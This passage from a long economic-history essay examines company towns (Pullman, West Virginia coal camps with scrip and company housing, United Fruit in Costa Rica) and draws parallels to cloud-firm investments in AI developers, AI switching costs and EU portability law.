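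Other evidence also suggests that Pullman did not pay its workers in scrip. Wickes told the Strike Commission about individual workers' pay checks, and 2,425 employees had savings accounts at the town's bank in July 1893. The attorney general of Illinois, who had every reason to mention scrip, left it out of a list of 25 complaints against the company. Workers could spend their pay in any town, although some had very little left after rent.

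### The 1898 judgment

The attorney general, Maurice Moloney, asked the courts to revoke the company's charter, the 1867 act of the state legislature that created it, because the company was doing things the charter did not allow. He did not base his case on wages or rents. The trial judge found for the company on almost every point. On 24 October 1898, the Supreme Court of Illinois reversed much of that decision in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*.

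The charter let the company make, buy, sell and operate railway cars, and hold whatever real estate "may be deemed necessary" for that business. The charter did not mention houses, so the company relied on implied powers, the powers a corporation needs to use the ones it expressly has. It argued that it needed skilled workers to make cars, and that they would not come unless there were homes for them. When it bought the land, there were at most 25 houses within two miles.

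Most of the judges held that an implied power must serve the corporation's purpose directly. They reasoned that workers need bread, medicine and schoolbooks as well as homes, but that these needs do not give a car maker the power to supply them all. They also rejected the claim of necessity because the site was close to Chicago and on a railway line, so private builders and shopkeepers would have come once they heard about the factory. Earlier courts had let mining and lumber companies build houses because those companies, unlike Pullman, had to work in remote places.

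George Pullman's testimony supports the judges' prediction. He said that a few hundred people lived in the area when he chose the site and that about 25,000 lived there by 1894. The town housed at most 12,000 of them, so other builders had provided homes for the rest.

The majority also objected to company ownership of a whole town on public policy grounds. They thought that streets and schools belonged under public control and that no single owner should decide how many shops a community had. Neither the company's good intentions nor the state's failure to object for 14 years changed their conclusion. The court let the company keep property more closely linked to its trade, such as its Chicago office building, even though it rented out part of the building.

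Three judges, Craig, Wilkin and Cartwright, wrote a joint dissent in *People ex rel. Moloney*. They read "necessary" to include anything useful and convenient for the business. If a small mining company could build 50 houses for its workers, they saw no legal reason a much larger company could not build 2,200. They suspected that the company's size and success had prompted the case, and they believed the town had wronged or injured no one. The Strike Commission's findings make that hard to accept, but the judges were ruling on the pleadings, which described the town entirely from the company's side.

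### The sale of the houses

George Pullman had died in 1897, and his successors were slow to sell. The court gave the company until 1904 to sell, and the company then negotiated five more years. It began selling the houses in 1907, according to the Newberry Library's *Financial Records*, a description of the company's ledgers. Residents had the first option to buy, at low prices and with small down payments and long mortgages.

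A family that struggled with the rent in 1894 and stayed therefore had to wait 13 years for the chance to buy. For those who bought, losing a job no longer meant losing a company house. But the sale gave them little extra power at work. The company had easily defeated its unions in a lockout in 1904, and it didn't reach its first major agreement with a Black union until 1937, when it came to terms with the porters who served passengers on its sleeping cars. A. Philip Randolph, who led the porters' union, did not work for the company, so it could not fire him.

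The company prospered after the sale and spent more than $5 million on its shops, so it evidently could make railway cars without owning a town. But the town's houses aged, its population fell, and it no longer had an owner who paid to maintain every street and park.

### Cloud firms and the AI developers they finance

The 1898 judgment was a form of structural separation, a rule or order that stops one firm from owning two linked businesses. The usual alternative is a behavioural remedy, which lets the firm keep both but restricts what it may do. For example, a court could have let the company keep its houses but forbidden it to favour tenants when it laid people off. Someone would then have had to check the reasons for each layoff. Selling the houses made those checks unnecessary because it removed the conflict of interest.

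The closest counterpart in AI is the relationship between cloud firms and the developers they finance. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered five companies to supply information about these deals. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships that Amazon and Google had with Anthropic. The three cloud firms had invested more than $20 billion in total, and the FTC noted that they also develop their own AI models.

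*FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) quotes FTC staff as saying that the partnerships gave the cloud firms varying degrees of "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". According to Tech Monitor, the staff mainly worried that other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers, and that the partner developers might find it harder to change cloud firms because of their contracts and the technical work involved. They also worried that the cloud firms could learn sensitive details of their partners' methods and business. For example, a cloud firm that saw a developer reserve chips for a large training run could prepare a competing model.

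The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and most of their data ended in September 2024. FTC chair Lina Khan warned in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The government changed within days. In August 2025, *Cloud and Competition Policy*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, still described the report's significance as uncertain.

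The largest AI developers also have more choice than Pullman's tenants did. Anthropic and OpenAI each work with more than one cloud firm, so they can play the firms off against each other to some extent. A smaller developer with one cloud partner and no other large investor is more like a worker living in a company house.

### Proposals and court cases in 2026

The most direct proposal so far comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, who wants to separate the ownership of AI infrastructure from that of AI systems (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 4 December 2026). Her framework is based on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. It would also require federal charters and safety testing.

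New legislation would probably be needed, because the argument that worked against Pullman is now of little use. American companies can usually incorporate for any lawful purpose, so a court could not find that a cloud firm lacks the power under its charter to own an AI developer. Congress could restore such limits by writing them into a federal charter.

The other route is competition law, but American judges have recently been unwilling to order break-ups under it. Two federal judges found that Google held illegal monopolies, one in online search and one in advertising technology. Neither broke up the company (Hendrix 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). In the advertising case, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell part of the business. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema chose behavioural remedies instead (Kirkwood 2026, *Can the EU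 Still Break Up Google?*). Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology firms, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

The former regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer concluded from the search case that the law needs to change (*Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, 2025). The European Commission may act separately. It has investigated Google's advertising business since 2021 and indicated that a forced sale could be necessary, although Kirkwood asks whether the EU could carry one out alone.

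American states can bring cases too. In 2026 the Justice Department settled its case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but the states that had joined the case continued and won. In August the journalist Karl Bode was still waiting to see whether the remedies would achieve anything. A state official also brought the case that led to the Pullman judgment, which came four years after the federal government helped defeat the strike.

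### Would separation raise costs?

One objection to separation is that two firms in a chain may charge more than one firm that does both jobs. Suppose customers would take 100 units of an AI service if it were free, and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. Computing is the only cost, at $20 a unit. A single firm that owns both the data centre and the model earns the most by charging $60. It sells 40 units and makes $40 on each, for a profit of $1,600.

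Now suppose the firm is split into a cloud firm and a developer, and neither has a competitor. The cloud firm earns most by charging the developer $60 for computing, and the developer then earns most by charging customers $80. Sales fall to 20 units, and combined profit falls to $1,200. Customers pay more and the firms earn less in total because each firm adds its own markup.

The result depends on the cloud firm having no competitors. If several cloud firms compete until computing costs the developer $20, the developer's best price is $60 again and the harm disappears. Cloud computing has several large suppliers, but AI chips have been scarce and their rental prices rose in 2026, so the real market is somewhere between the two cases.

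A partnership also avoids only part of the double markup, because the cloud firm still charges its partner for computing. Making Amazon sell its share of Anthropic would therefore lose less of this saving than making Google give up Gemini, which Google builds and runs itself.

The other objection is that developers would lose investment. The $20 billion in the FTC's study would cover less than five months of OpenAI's computing costs in 2026, which it expected to total $50 billion, but cloud firms may have invested much more since the study ended. Pullman is little help in judging this risk because its houses earned less than 4 percent a year, so the company gave up a poor investment. Cloud firms hope for far higher returns from AI and might build fewer data centres if they could not share in the profits.

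A narrower rule could ban the ownership stakes but still allow long contracts for computing. Cloud firms would keep their large customers, which would give them a reason to keep building. But the developers would still depend on cloud firms for chips, much as people who bought their houses in Pullman still depended on the factory for work.

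## Appalachian coal camps: pay, debt and leaving

People who bought their houses in Pullman could lose a job at the factory and still have a home. Few miners in southern West Virginia could buy a house, because a coal company usually owned all the land around its mine. Boal and Ransom report that 79 percent of the state's coal miners lived in company housing in the early 1920s. But miners changed jobs often, and economists disagree about how much companies could underpay workers who were so ready to leave.

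### Houses, roads and police

In the spring of 1920, the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, signed up several thousand men in Mingo County, on the Kentucky border. Companies there dismissed men who joined and tried to evict miners without even the usual five days' notice. In May, armed men from the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency evicted seven families at one camp. A gunfight in the town of Matewan then killed ten people, including seven of the agency's men.

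The companies turned to the courts. In a test case, the Wilhelmina Coal Company argued that a miner, B. H. Young, was its servant and not its tenant, so his right to the house ended with his job. His lawyers replied that he paid rent every two weeks, which entitled him to two weeks' notice. The judge directed the jury to find for the company, and the state's highest court declined to review the case. Hundreds of miners then left their houses, and some families spent months in tents.

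The companies needed the houses because replacement workers had nowhere else to live. *Unfettered*, a Bet On It blog post by an admirer of unregulated labour markets, quotes a 1998 article in which Price Fishback gives this as one reason companies owned housing. Fishback adds that miners also had reasons not to buy. A house beside an isolated mine could lose most of its value if the mine closed, and owning one would have made it harder for a miner to quit.

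A company that owned the land could control who came in. The Senate Committee on Education and Labor's *Investigation of Paint Creek Coal Fields of West Virginia* (1914) lists the causes of a long and violent strike in another part of the state. Miners could not buy homes, only private roads led to the schools and stores, and the post offices were inside the company stores. Companies watched strangers closely and excluded anyone they objected to.

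Some company guards were also deputy sheriffs, so they had legal authority. In Logan County, the coal operators' association paid the sheriff $32,700 a year for 25 deputies, or about $1,300 each. This cost the companies about a third of a cent per ton of coal. The deputies escorted the payroll, but they also beat union sympathisers and drove organisers out of the county. A 1913 state law banned sheriffs from appointing deputies as private guards but set no penalty. The governor condemned the Logan arrangement but said he had no power to stop it.

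### Scrip and debt

Scrip came as metal tokens or books of paper coupons. A miner who had earned $22 since the last payday could draw up to $22 in scrip, and the company charged it against his pay at once. The store took scrip at face value, but companies would not exchange it for cash, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Scrip*.

A miner who needed cash before payday could sell his scrip to a saloon or an independent shopkeeper, if the company allowed it. *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* (Fishback, 1986) cites a federal finding that these buyers paid 65 to 85 percent of face value in 1908. At 75 percent, a miner gave up $10 of his coming wages for $7.50, much like taking a very expensive short loan. Fishback warns against using the discount to measure how much the company store overcharged, because miners often sold scrip to buy things the company didn't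 offer.

Scrip also encouraged people to spend. The superintendent of the Lundale Coal Company admitted that its theatres would have drawn smaller audiences if miners had not been able to buy tickets with scrip.

Fishback found that most coal miners did not owe money to the company store, contrary to the popular image of miners kept in the camps by debt. They received scrip as an advance on their pay and the rest in cash, and companies seldom carried a miner's debt for more than two weeks. At one Virginia company, outstanding debt averaged 2 percent of store sales between 1910 and 1947.

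New arrivals were at greater risk from debt because companies paid the fares of workers they recruited from a distance and expected them to work off the money. The West Virginia Encyclopedia describes "vicious incidents of debt peonage", or forced labour to repay a debt, in the years before 1917. The Senate committee found no system of peonage in the areas it investigated. Debt also didn't always stop workers from leaving. At the Stonega mines in Virginia, 16 to 37 percent of the men whose fares were paid between 1910 and 1923 left without working, often for other mines.

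### One miner's pay

A sworn pay list from a large West Virginia coal company shows what 266 men earned in the second half of November 1920. On average they earned $79.31, owed the company $26.16 and received $53.15 in cash. The list does not break down what they owed, but the usual charges in the state at that time allow a reasonable reconstruction for an average miner:

| Half-month account | Amount |
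|---|---|
| Earnings | $79.31 |
| Rent for a four-room house | −$4.00 |
| Electric light and coal for the house | −$1.50 |
| Doctor and hospital | −$1.00 |
| Tool sharpening and wash house | −$0.50 |
| Blasting powder | −$3.24 |
| Company store | −$15.92 |
| **Cash on payday** | **$53.15** |

The powder charge is an estimate that applies the 62 percent markup found in 1913 to an assumed company cost of $2. The store charge is the rest of the $26.16. This miner kept 67 percent of his earnings in cash, which he could spend anywhere he could reach.

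The same charges were much harder to bear when work was short. If the miner worked a quarter as much, he would earn $19.83. Rent and the other fixed charges would still take $7, leaving $12.83 for powder and food, and the food alone had cost him $15.92. The company issued scrip only up to what he had earned, so he would have to buy less food or ask for credit.

Individual miners also differed widely from the average. One man on the list earned $107.50 and took home $7.25, while another earned $72 and took home $6.45. A miner with a good wage could therefore end up with too little cash to move. These accounts do not prove that the company overcharged either man, because both may have bought furniture or fed large families that fortnight.

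### Were the miners underpaid?

Fishback argues that because miners could compare whole jobs, including rent and store prices as well as wages, a mine with an expensive store would have had to pay more to keep its workers. One nonunion operator attracted miners during a boom by cutting store prices "to the bone". Companies that offered exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 percent less than others, which suggests that miners would accept lower pay for better housing.

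Store prices fit this account fairly well. The United States Coal Commission found in 1922 that company stores in southern West Virginia charged 4.2 percent more than independent ones. Fishback regards this as the most that companies could gain from their stores' convenient location. Miners there spent about 45 percent of their budgets on food, so the difference in food prices came to roughly 2 percent of their spending. Freight costs explained some of the price gap between mining districts and towns. They accounted for about half of the extra price of flour in the New River district compared with Charleston, the state capital, and 22 percent of the extra for oats.

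Miners also left often. By Fishback's figures, about 115 workers left a coal mine's payroll in 1921 for every 100 it employed on average, nearly the same rate as in factories with fewer than 1,000 workers. But this figure includes everyone gone for more than a month, even workers the company had dismissed, so it overstates how many chose to leave.

Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, used county data on nonunion mining in West Virginia from 1897 to 1932 to estimate how much wages had to rise to attract more miners, immediately and in the long run. A mine that cut wages by 1 percent would have lost at least 2 percent of its miners within a year and most of them eventually.

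Under the standard monopsony formula, an employer who cared only about the current year could therefore have kept the gap between the value a miner added and his wage as high as 50 percent of the wage. In the long run, the gap would have been close to zero. Boal's estimate is a weighted average of the two. For example, if an employer gave the current year a tenth of the weight, the gap would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0, or 5 percent. Boal also found a gap of about 5 percent for employers who planned ahead.

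Boyd compared whole mining districts and reached a less favorable conclusion about company towns. Food prices were as much as 15 percent lower, and incomes were higher, in places such as Illinois and Ohio, where few miners lived in company towns. Boyd found that incomes adjusted for food prices were about 70 percent higher in a district such as Illinois.

Most of that gap came from differences in pay rather than store prices. If food in Illinois was 15 percent cheaper, a 70 percent gap in real income implies that miners there earned about 45 percent more in money (1.70 × 0.85 = 1.445). The 70 percent figure also applies the difference in food prices to all spending. If everything else cost the same in both places, the gap in real income would be closer to 50 or 55 percent.

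Boyd inferred that miners moved easily between mines in the same district but not between districts. Competition would then have stopped a West Virginia mine from paying much less than its neighbours, while all of them could pay far less than mines in Illinois. An earlier study, *The economics of the coal company town* (Boyd 1993), supports the inference about movement within districts. In West Virginia counties between 1901 and 1910, having fewer employers did not lower miners' wages, though it did lower the daily pay of trackmen, who were apparently boys and young men.

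The second part is less certain. Fishback points to substantial movement in and out of coal mining, as well as between neighbouring mines. Illinois was also completely unionised, while the union had few members in the southernmost counties of West Virginia. Part of the 70 percent may therefore reflect what a union could win rather than how hard it was to move. The two explanations can overlap, because a West Virginia miner could earn Illinois wages only if an Illinois mine had a job for him.

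In *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, Rubens (2022) studied an earlier period in Illinois, from 1884 to 1902, and found that 43 percent of the mining towns had only one coal firm and 75 percent had three or fewer. The average town was 6.6 miles from the next. Miners had no cars or local passenger trains and had to carry their own supplies, so changing employers often meant moving house. These isolated towns had few employers, but they were not full company towns because the mines did not pay for miners' housing.

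Rubens (2024), in a draft of *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption* that was revised in 2025, estimated that a 1 percent wage cut would have led a mine to lose about 3.8 percent of its skilled miners. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.7. Unions had some bargaining power, but if employers had held all of it, wages would have been about 21 percent below what a miner added to revenue. If the two sides had been equally strong, the draft's formula would give a gap of about 12 percent.

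The strikes of 1897 and 1898 provide a separate test of whether mines held down wages by hiring fewer people. A mine that did so should hire more when a union forces the wage up, because it no longer gains by staying small. Miners struck at 28 percent of Illinois mines, and wages rose at 90 percent of those. Output at the striking mines rose by about 27 percent compared with the others, as this theory predicts. But output may already have been growing faster at those mines before the strikes.

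Rubens cites Boal's article as evidence of substantial employer power, although Boal concluded that West Virginia operators had little, if any. The different periods they studied help reconcile their estimates. Rubens studied towns before the car arrived, while Boal's data run to 1932, when miners had more ways to reach another job. The evidence as a whole suggests that a typical mine could not pay much less than the mines around it, but it doesn't show that miners in southern West Virginia were well paid.

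### What the wage figures leave out

Boal compared wages with what competing employers would have paid, which may be much less than a union could have won. In 1920, thirteen mines in Mingo County paid an average of 45 cents a ton for loading machine-cut coal in the main working areas. The union rate at a seam with similar conditions was 69.3 cents. The Mingo figures came from union members and are incomplete, so the comparison is rough. But if it is approximately right, a miner could have earned 5 percent less than the competitive wage and a third less than the union wage.

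Nonunion mines also commonly paid by the carload without weighing the coal. A superintendent could insist on fuller cars, which lowered pay per ton without changing the official rate. Union contracts provided for someone to check the weight.

Quitting did little to protect a miner's right to organise, because nearly every mine in some southern counties refused to employ union members. Many operators required new workers to sign a "yellow-dog contract", a promise not to join a union, and the US Supreme Court upheld such contracts in a West Virginia case in 1917. One federal injunction forbade union officials in the state to say that a strike existed. In 1921, thousands of armed miners marched on Logan County to challenge this system, and federal troops ended the fighting.

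These restrictions can also make wage data misleading. A miner who lost his home for joining a union, and whom deputies then drove out of the county, counts as a departure, just like one who left for better pay. If both found other jobs quickly, the figures make the workforce look mobile and the labour market competitive.

### Laws against scrip

British lawmakers tried to end payment in goods long before the unions won in West Virginia. The Truck Act of 1831, named after an old word for barter, required employers in many industries, including coal, to pay wages in coin, and a second act in 1887 covered most other manual workers. Coal companies kept issuing scrip anyway. Tan (2011), in *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain*, estimates that in the third quarter of the nineteenth century the total value of scrip was at least 9 to 24 percent of the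 value of the banknotes issued by English country banks or Scottish banks. Parliament replaced the Truck Acts in 1986.

American courts were more hostile to these laws. Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a law against scrip wages in 1886, in *Godcharles v. Wigeman*. As *Contested Meanings of Freedom* (2013) explains, the court held that the legislature could not dictate the terms on which competent working men sold their labour. West Virginia's highest court rejected a similar law in 1889. But in 1901 the US Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that required employers to redeem their store orders in cash.

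West Virginia passed a new law in 1891 that treated scrip as a promise to pay its face value in money, but the penalties were negligible and nobody enforced them. Companies could still issue scrip as an advance on wages, which was how most of them already used it. In 1925 the legislature passed another law, written by coal company lobbyists, that made scrip non-transferable. This mainly hurt the independent shops that had been accepting it. According to Athey, some large companies also avoided state laws on company stores by making their stores separate corporations.

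The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage that employers could not pay in scrip, but scrip survived as a form of credit until the 1950s. These laws failed mostly because they regulated the form of payment, while miners still depended on the employer for a house, a job and often the nearest shop.

### What ended the system

The union grew quickly in West Virginia during the First World War, from 6,000 members at the start of 1917 to a claimed 53,000 by 1921. In 1923 most of the Fairmont field, in the north of the state, still worked under a union agreement, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1924). But no law required operators to keep dealing with the union, and when coal prices fell they abandoned their agreements. By the early 1930s the union had lost nearly all its members in the state.

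Congress changed this in stages. In 1932 it made yellow-dog contracts unenforceable in federal courts and limited injunctions against strikes. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 gave workers the right to organise and bargain collectively, and the union signed up most of the southern Appalachian miners within months. That autumn, the federal code for the coal industry barred companies from requiring miners to live in company houses or shop at company stores. The Supreme Court struck down the 1933 act two years later, but by then the union had contracts. The Wagner Act of 1935 restored the right to organise and created a federal board to enforce it.

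The companies still owned the houses and stores. *Miner's Pay Stub, 1945*, from a Pennsylvania coal town, lists union dues among the deductions, alongside rent and company store charges. The union had begun collecting its dues the same way the companies collected their own charges. A miner could now live in a company house and belong to a union, which the Mingo County companies had evicted people to prevent.

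Cars and roads did more to end the towns themselves. A miner with a car could shop elsewhere or drive to another mine without moving his family. Mail-order shopping and wider access to credit also weakened the company stores, and mechanisation and mine closures later emptied many camps. This took decades, and roads alone did not protect union members from dismissal. Of the three changes, the labour laws probably did the most to shift power, because the union's position changed greatly in 1933 while the roads and houses had barely changed from the year before. The laws also depended on miners who were ready to join the union as soon as it was safe.

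### What it costs to leave an AI provider

Prepaid credits are the closest thing to scrip for most AI customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell businesses credits to spend on their models, and under terms in force in 2025, unused credits expired after a year without a refund. Cloud firms also give start-ups free credits, sometimes worth more than $100,000, that work only on their own services. Although miners drew scrip against wages they had already earned, while AI customers choose to buy credits or get them free, both have a reason to keep buying from the same company until the balance runs out.

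Stored memory makes switching assistants harder in a different way. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and writing style becomes more useful over time, and a new one starts without that knowledge. Users can download their ChatGPT conversations, and in 2025 Anthropic began letting people import memories from another assistant into Claude. But the way an assistant uses years of conversations is harder to reproduce than a list of remembered facts.

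Custom tools are often the largest expense when a business switches AI providers. A company may pay to fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. The company can keep the examples, but it usually cannot move the fine-tuned model to another provider, so it has to pay for the training and testing again. Shared standards reduce some of the work of switching. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, lets different models connect to the same database or calendar. Developers still have to check that the new model uses those connections correctly.

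Cloud firms have also charged customers to move data out. Moving 50 terabytes would cost about $4,500 at 9 cents a gigabyte, which is close to a standard list price for small volumes. Google, Amazon and Microsoft said in 2024 that they would waive these fees for customers leaving altogether.

Suppose a business has that much data to move, $10,000 in unused credits and a product that would cost $50,000 to rebuild around another model. Leaving would cost $64,500, of which the transfer fee would be only 7 percent. The business could use up its credits before leaving but would still have to rebuild the product.

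### What European law requires

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud computing and similar online services. A hosted AI model appears to fit the Act's definition, although the definition does not mention AI. Providers can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months. The old provider may charge only the costs it directly incurs from the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that.

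The provider must hand over the data that customers entered and the data generated by their use of the service, but not its own trade secrets. This should cover a company's documents, prompts and saved outputs. It is less clear whether it covers a fine-tuned model, since the underlying model belongs to the provider. Only providers of basic infrastructure services have to help customers get comparable results after a move. Other providers must mainly offer open interfaces and export the data in a usable format, so customers have no guarantee that a prompt will work as well on a new model.

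The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early and lets providers charge at cost for transferring data between two services a customer uses at the same time. The second exception matters because a business that already uses two providers can move work between them at short notice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for some custom-made services under older contracts.

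The Digital Markets Act has stronger rules for fewer companies, the "gatekeepers" that the Commission has designated because many businesses need their services to reach customers. A gatekeeper must give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data they provided or generated on the covered service. The list of covered services, drawn up in 2022, includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models. An AI feature inside a designated search engine may come under the Act while a similar independent chatbot does not. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

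The General Data Protection Regulation also gives people in the EU a general right to take their personal data elsewhere. European regulators say in their guidance that this includes data a service collected by observing someone, but not conclusions it drew from that data. For instance, a user could demand the messages in which she described her symptoms, but not necessarily the assistant's conclusion that she worries about her health.

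All these rules make it easier for a customer to leave, but they do much less for one who wants to stay and whose provider closes the account. A miner with a five-day lease could likewise be forced out of his house, and a right to take his furniture with him would not have let him stay.

### Changing providers and doing without them

Boyd's distinction between moving within a district and leaving it is useful here, even though the size of the Illinois gap is open to dispute. Suppose three AI providers each charge a business $1,000 a month for the same work, and switching between them would cost the equivalent of $200 a month. One provider alone can raise its price to about $1,200 before the business switches.

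If all three providers raise their prices to $1,600, the business saves nothing by switching, so it will keep paying unless it can do the work more cheaply without them. If employees would cost $4,000 a month, the providers could charge up to about $4,000 before the business gave up AI. A portability law that cut the switching cost to $50 would lower the most one provider could charge if it raised its price alone from $1,200 to $1,050, but the limit when all three raise prices would stay at $4,000.

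AI providers could all raise their prices without any secret agreement, for example because chips had become more expensive. They could also arrive at the same terms of service this way, and a customer can escape one provider's unusual rule by switching, but not a rule that all of them have adopted. The southern West Virginia mines competed for workers, but many of them refused to employ union members, so competition on pay did not give miners a choice about joining the union.

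AI customers are still better off than those miners in one respect, because most of them did the same work without AI a few years ago. A business can lose that advantage by dismissing the employees who used to do the work, since it would then have to hire and train replacements before it could stop using AI. That might raise its cost of leaving from $4,000 a month to $6,000. It could also leave by running an open-weight model, if one were good enough for the job. Otherwise, it may have to keep some of those employees and accept a higher wage bill to preserve the option of leaving.

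## United Fruit in Costa Rica: why alternatives mattered

The United Fruit Company of Boston bought up rival banana firms in Costa Rica but never controlled the highland coffee farms, which needed pickers every year. Its banana workers could therefore leave for coffee work. Two economists have argued that this competition for workers is why people on the company's land ended up better off than their neighbours. A business that uses AI can keep a similar alternative by employing people who could do its work without AI, but unlike the banana workers, it has to pay for that alternative.

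### The concession

In 1884 Costa Rica could not pay the American contractor Minor Keith for a railway to the Caribbean coast, so it gave him land instead. Warner (2007), in *People Need More Than Just Bananas*, says he received 324,000 tax-free hectares and use of the railway for 99 years. Keith had planted bananas beside the tracks to feed his workers and found he could export them. In 1899 he merged his business with a competitor to form United Fruit, which by 1930 had absorbed more than 20 rivals. Q Costa Rica, a news site, says the company waged price wars against rivals that would not sell.

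United Fruit's land eventually covered almost 9 percent of Costa Rica. The company was the only employer on that land and required its workers to live on the plantations. A typical 800-acre farm needed about 150 people year-round, and its camp had houses, a shop, a school and an electricity plant. The company also had a hospital where residents could give birth, and its railway had a funeral car to carry the dead to the grave.

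Outsiders got little of this. The company discouraged people from coming and going, partly for fear of malaria, and its hospitals mostly treated workers and their families.

### A boundary redrawn in 1904

Comparing company land with the rest of Costa Rica would not show how United Fruit affected living standards, because the company had chosen flat land near the coast. *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2019) identifies one stretch of the boundary where neither the company nor the government had chosen the land for its quality. The two had disagreed about the limits of the concession, and in 1904 the legislature settled the dispute by making the Reventazón River the border. Where a farm already straddled the river, officials assigned the whole farm to one side. The law also banned selling the government's share back to the company, so the boundary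 did not move.

The land on the two sides was almost identical. Within 5 kilometres of this border, the average elevation was 38.6 metres inside the concession and 38.2 metres outside. Hardly anyone had lived on either side before the company came. An 1864 census counted 545 people on the entire Caribbean coast.

The economists then used census records from 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011 to estimate an equation of this form:

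household poverty = γ × (inside the concession) + f(latitude, longitude) + other characteristics + census year

The function f captures gradual changes across the landscape, such as increasing distance from a port. γ measures any sudden jump at the border, which gradual changes cannot explain. The censuses after 1973 did not measure income or consumption directly, so the economists counted a household as poor if it fell short in at least one of four areas: housing, sanitation, education, and the capacity to earn and consume.

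Households inside the old concession were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, a gap equal to 26 percent of the sample's average poverty rate of 48.1 percent. The gap disappeared when the economists recalculated it with the border moved 2 kilometres in either direction. It remained when they looked only at households on the "wrong" side of the river, which suggests that the river did not cause it.

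Migration by better-off people does not explain the gap either. In 1927, migrants to company areas were less likely than other migrants to own property or be able to read.

### How firm are the figures?

The 2019 draft's summary states that households inside were 26 percent less likely to be poor in 1973 and that 63 percent of the gap closed over the next three decades, but the 26 percent is an average over all four censuses. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten changed both numbers in a 2020 draft. The summary of the version published in Econometrica, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten 2022), leaves out such percentages and reports a "positive and persistent effect on living standards".

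Méndez and Van Patten's 2022 supplement to the published article adds a test on a longer stretch of border, covering every segment where the land on the two sides was similar. It gives a different picture of what happened over time:

| Version | Border used | Poverty gap | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | 1904 segment | 26% (average, 1973–2011) | 63% in three decades |
| 2020 draft | 1904 segment | 29% in 1973 | 56% in four decades |
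| 2022 supplement | All similar segments | 10.2 points in 1973, 9.5 in 2011 | 7% |

The 1973 estimate in the last row has a standard error of 5.1 points, so the true gap that year could have been anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Every version shows less poverty inside the concession, but how quickly the neighbours caught up is uncertain.

Other measures also show a lasting difference. In satellite images from 1992 to 2013, the former company land is 21 percent brighter at night, which implies about 6 percent more economic output. An estimate based on household surveys puts income per person 9.6 percent higher.

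### Competing with coffee

The company spent money on schools to keep its workers, according to its own reports. Bananas need labour all year, while coffee farms paid well for a short harvest. In 1922 the company's medical department complained that workers left as soon as they had got used to the job and saved a little money. Turnover reached 100 percent, so the company had to hire as many people in a year as it employed.

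A 1925 report recommended that United Fruit provide gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, because otherwise the company could not expect to keep its workers. The company came to spend more per pupil and per patient than the government did, sometimes twice as much.

A made-up example shows why an employer might prefer this to raising wages. Suppose a worker could earn $100 a month in coffee, but moving there would cost him the equivalent of $10 a month. To keep him, the company has to offer something worth $90, which it could pay in cash. But if a clinic costs $4 per worker and each worker values it at $10, the company can provide the clinic, pay him $80, and spend only $84. If moving cost $30 instead, the company would only have to offer something worth $70, so it could keep the clinic and cut his wage to $60.

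The economists built a much larger model on the same principle. It has many regions, and its schools and hospitals also make workers more productive. They estimated that the company raised the country's welfare by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. Ramondo (2020), who discussed a draft at a conference, summed up the argument that mobility and an attractive alternative offset the company's power as the only employer.

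The model also implies that people were better off with one dominant employer than they would have been with perfect competition for labour, because competing employers would have paid higher wages but built less. That result depends on assuming that schools and hospitals raise productivity. The welfare figures come from the drafts. In 2021 Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten still summarised the model as showing that the company's effect on welfare grew with mobility, but in the published summary they claim only that its investment grew with mobility.

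Evidence from coffee-growing areas suggests that households were less likely to be poor later where workers had better alternatives, but the size of the effect is less clear. In 2019 the economists reported that where workers' alternatives were 10 percent better in 1973, households were 0.01 percent less likely to be poor in 2011, which is practically nothing. In the 2020 draft, an improvement of one percentage point was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of poverty.

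Black Costa Ricans provide a further test because restrictions on their movement kept them from leaving the Caribbean coast for the Pacific side. In 2000 and 2011, the gap in poverty rates between company land and land outside it was 7 points for households with a Black member and 14 points for other households. The difference between these gaps is imprecisely estimated, but it matches the theory's prediction.

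These workers gained much less from organizing and striking than from being able to leave for other work. The main union on the Pacific plantations had 104 members in 1952. A strike in 1953 won nothing, and one in 1955 won minor improvements, mostly to housing.

### What the study leaves out

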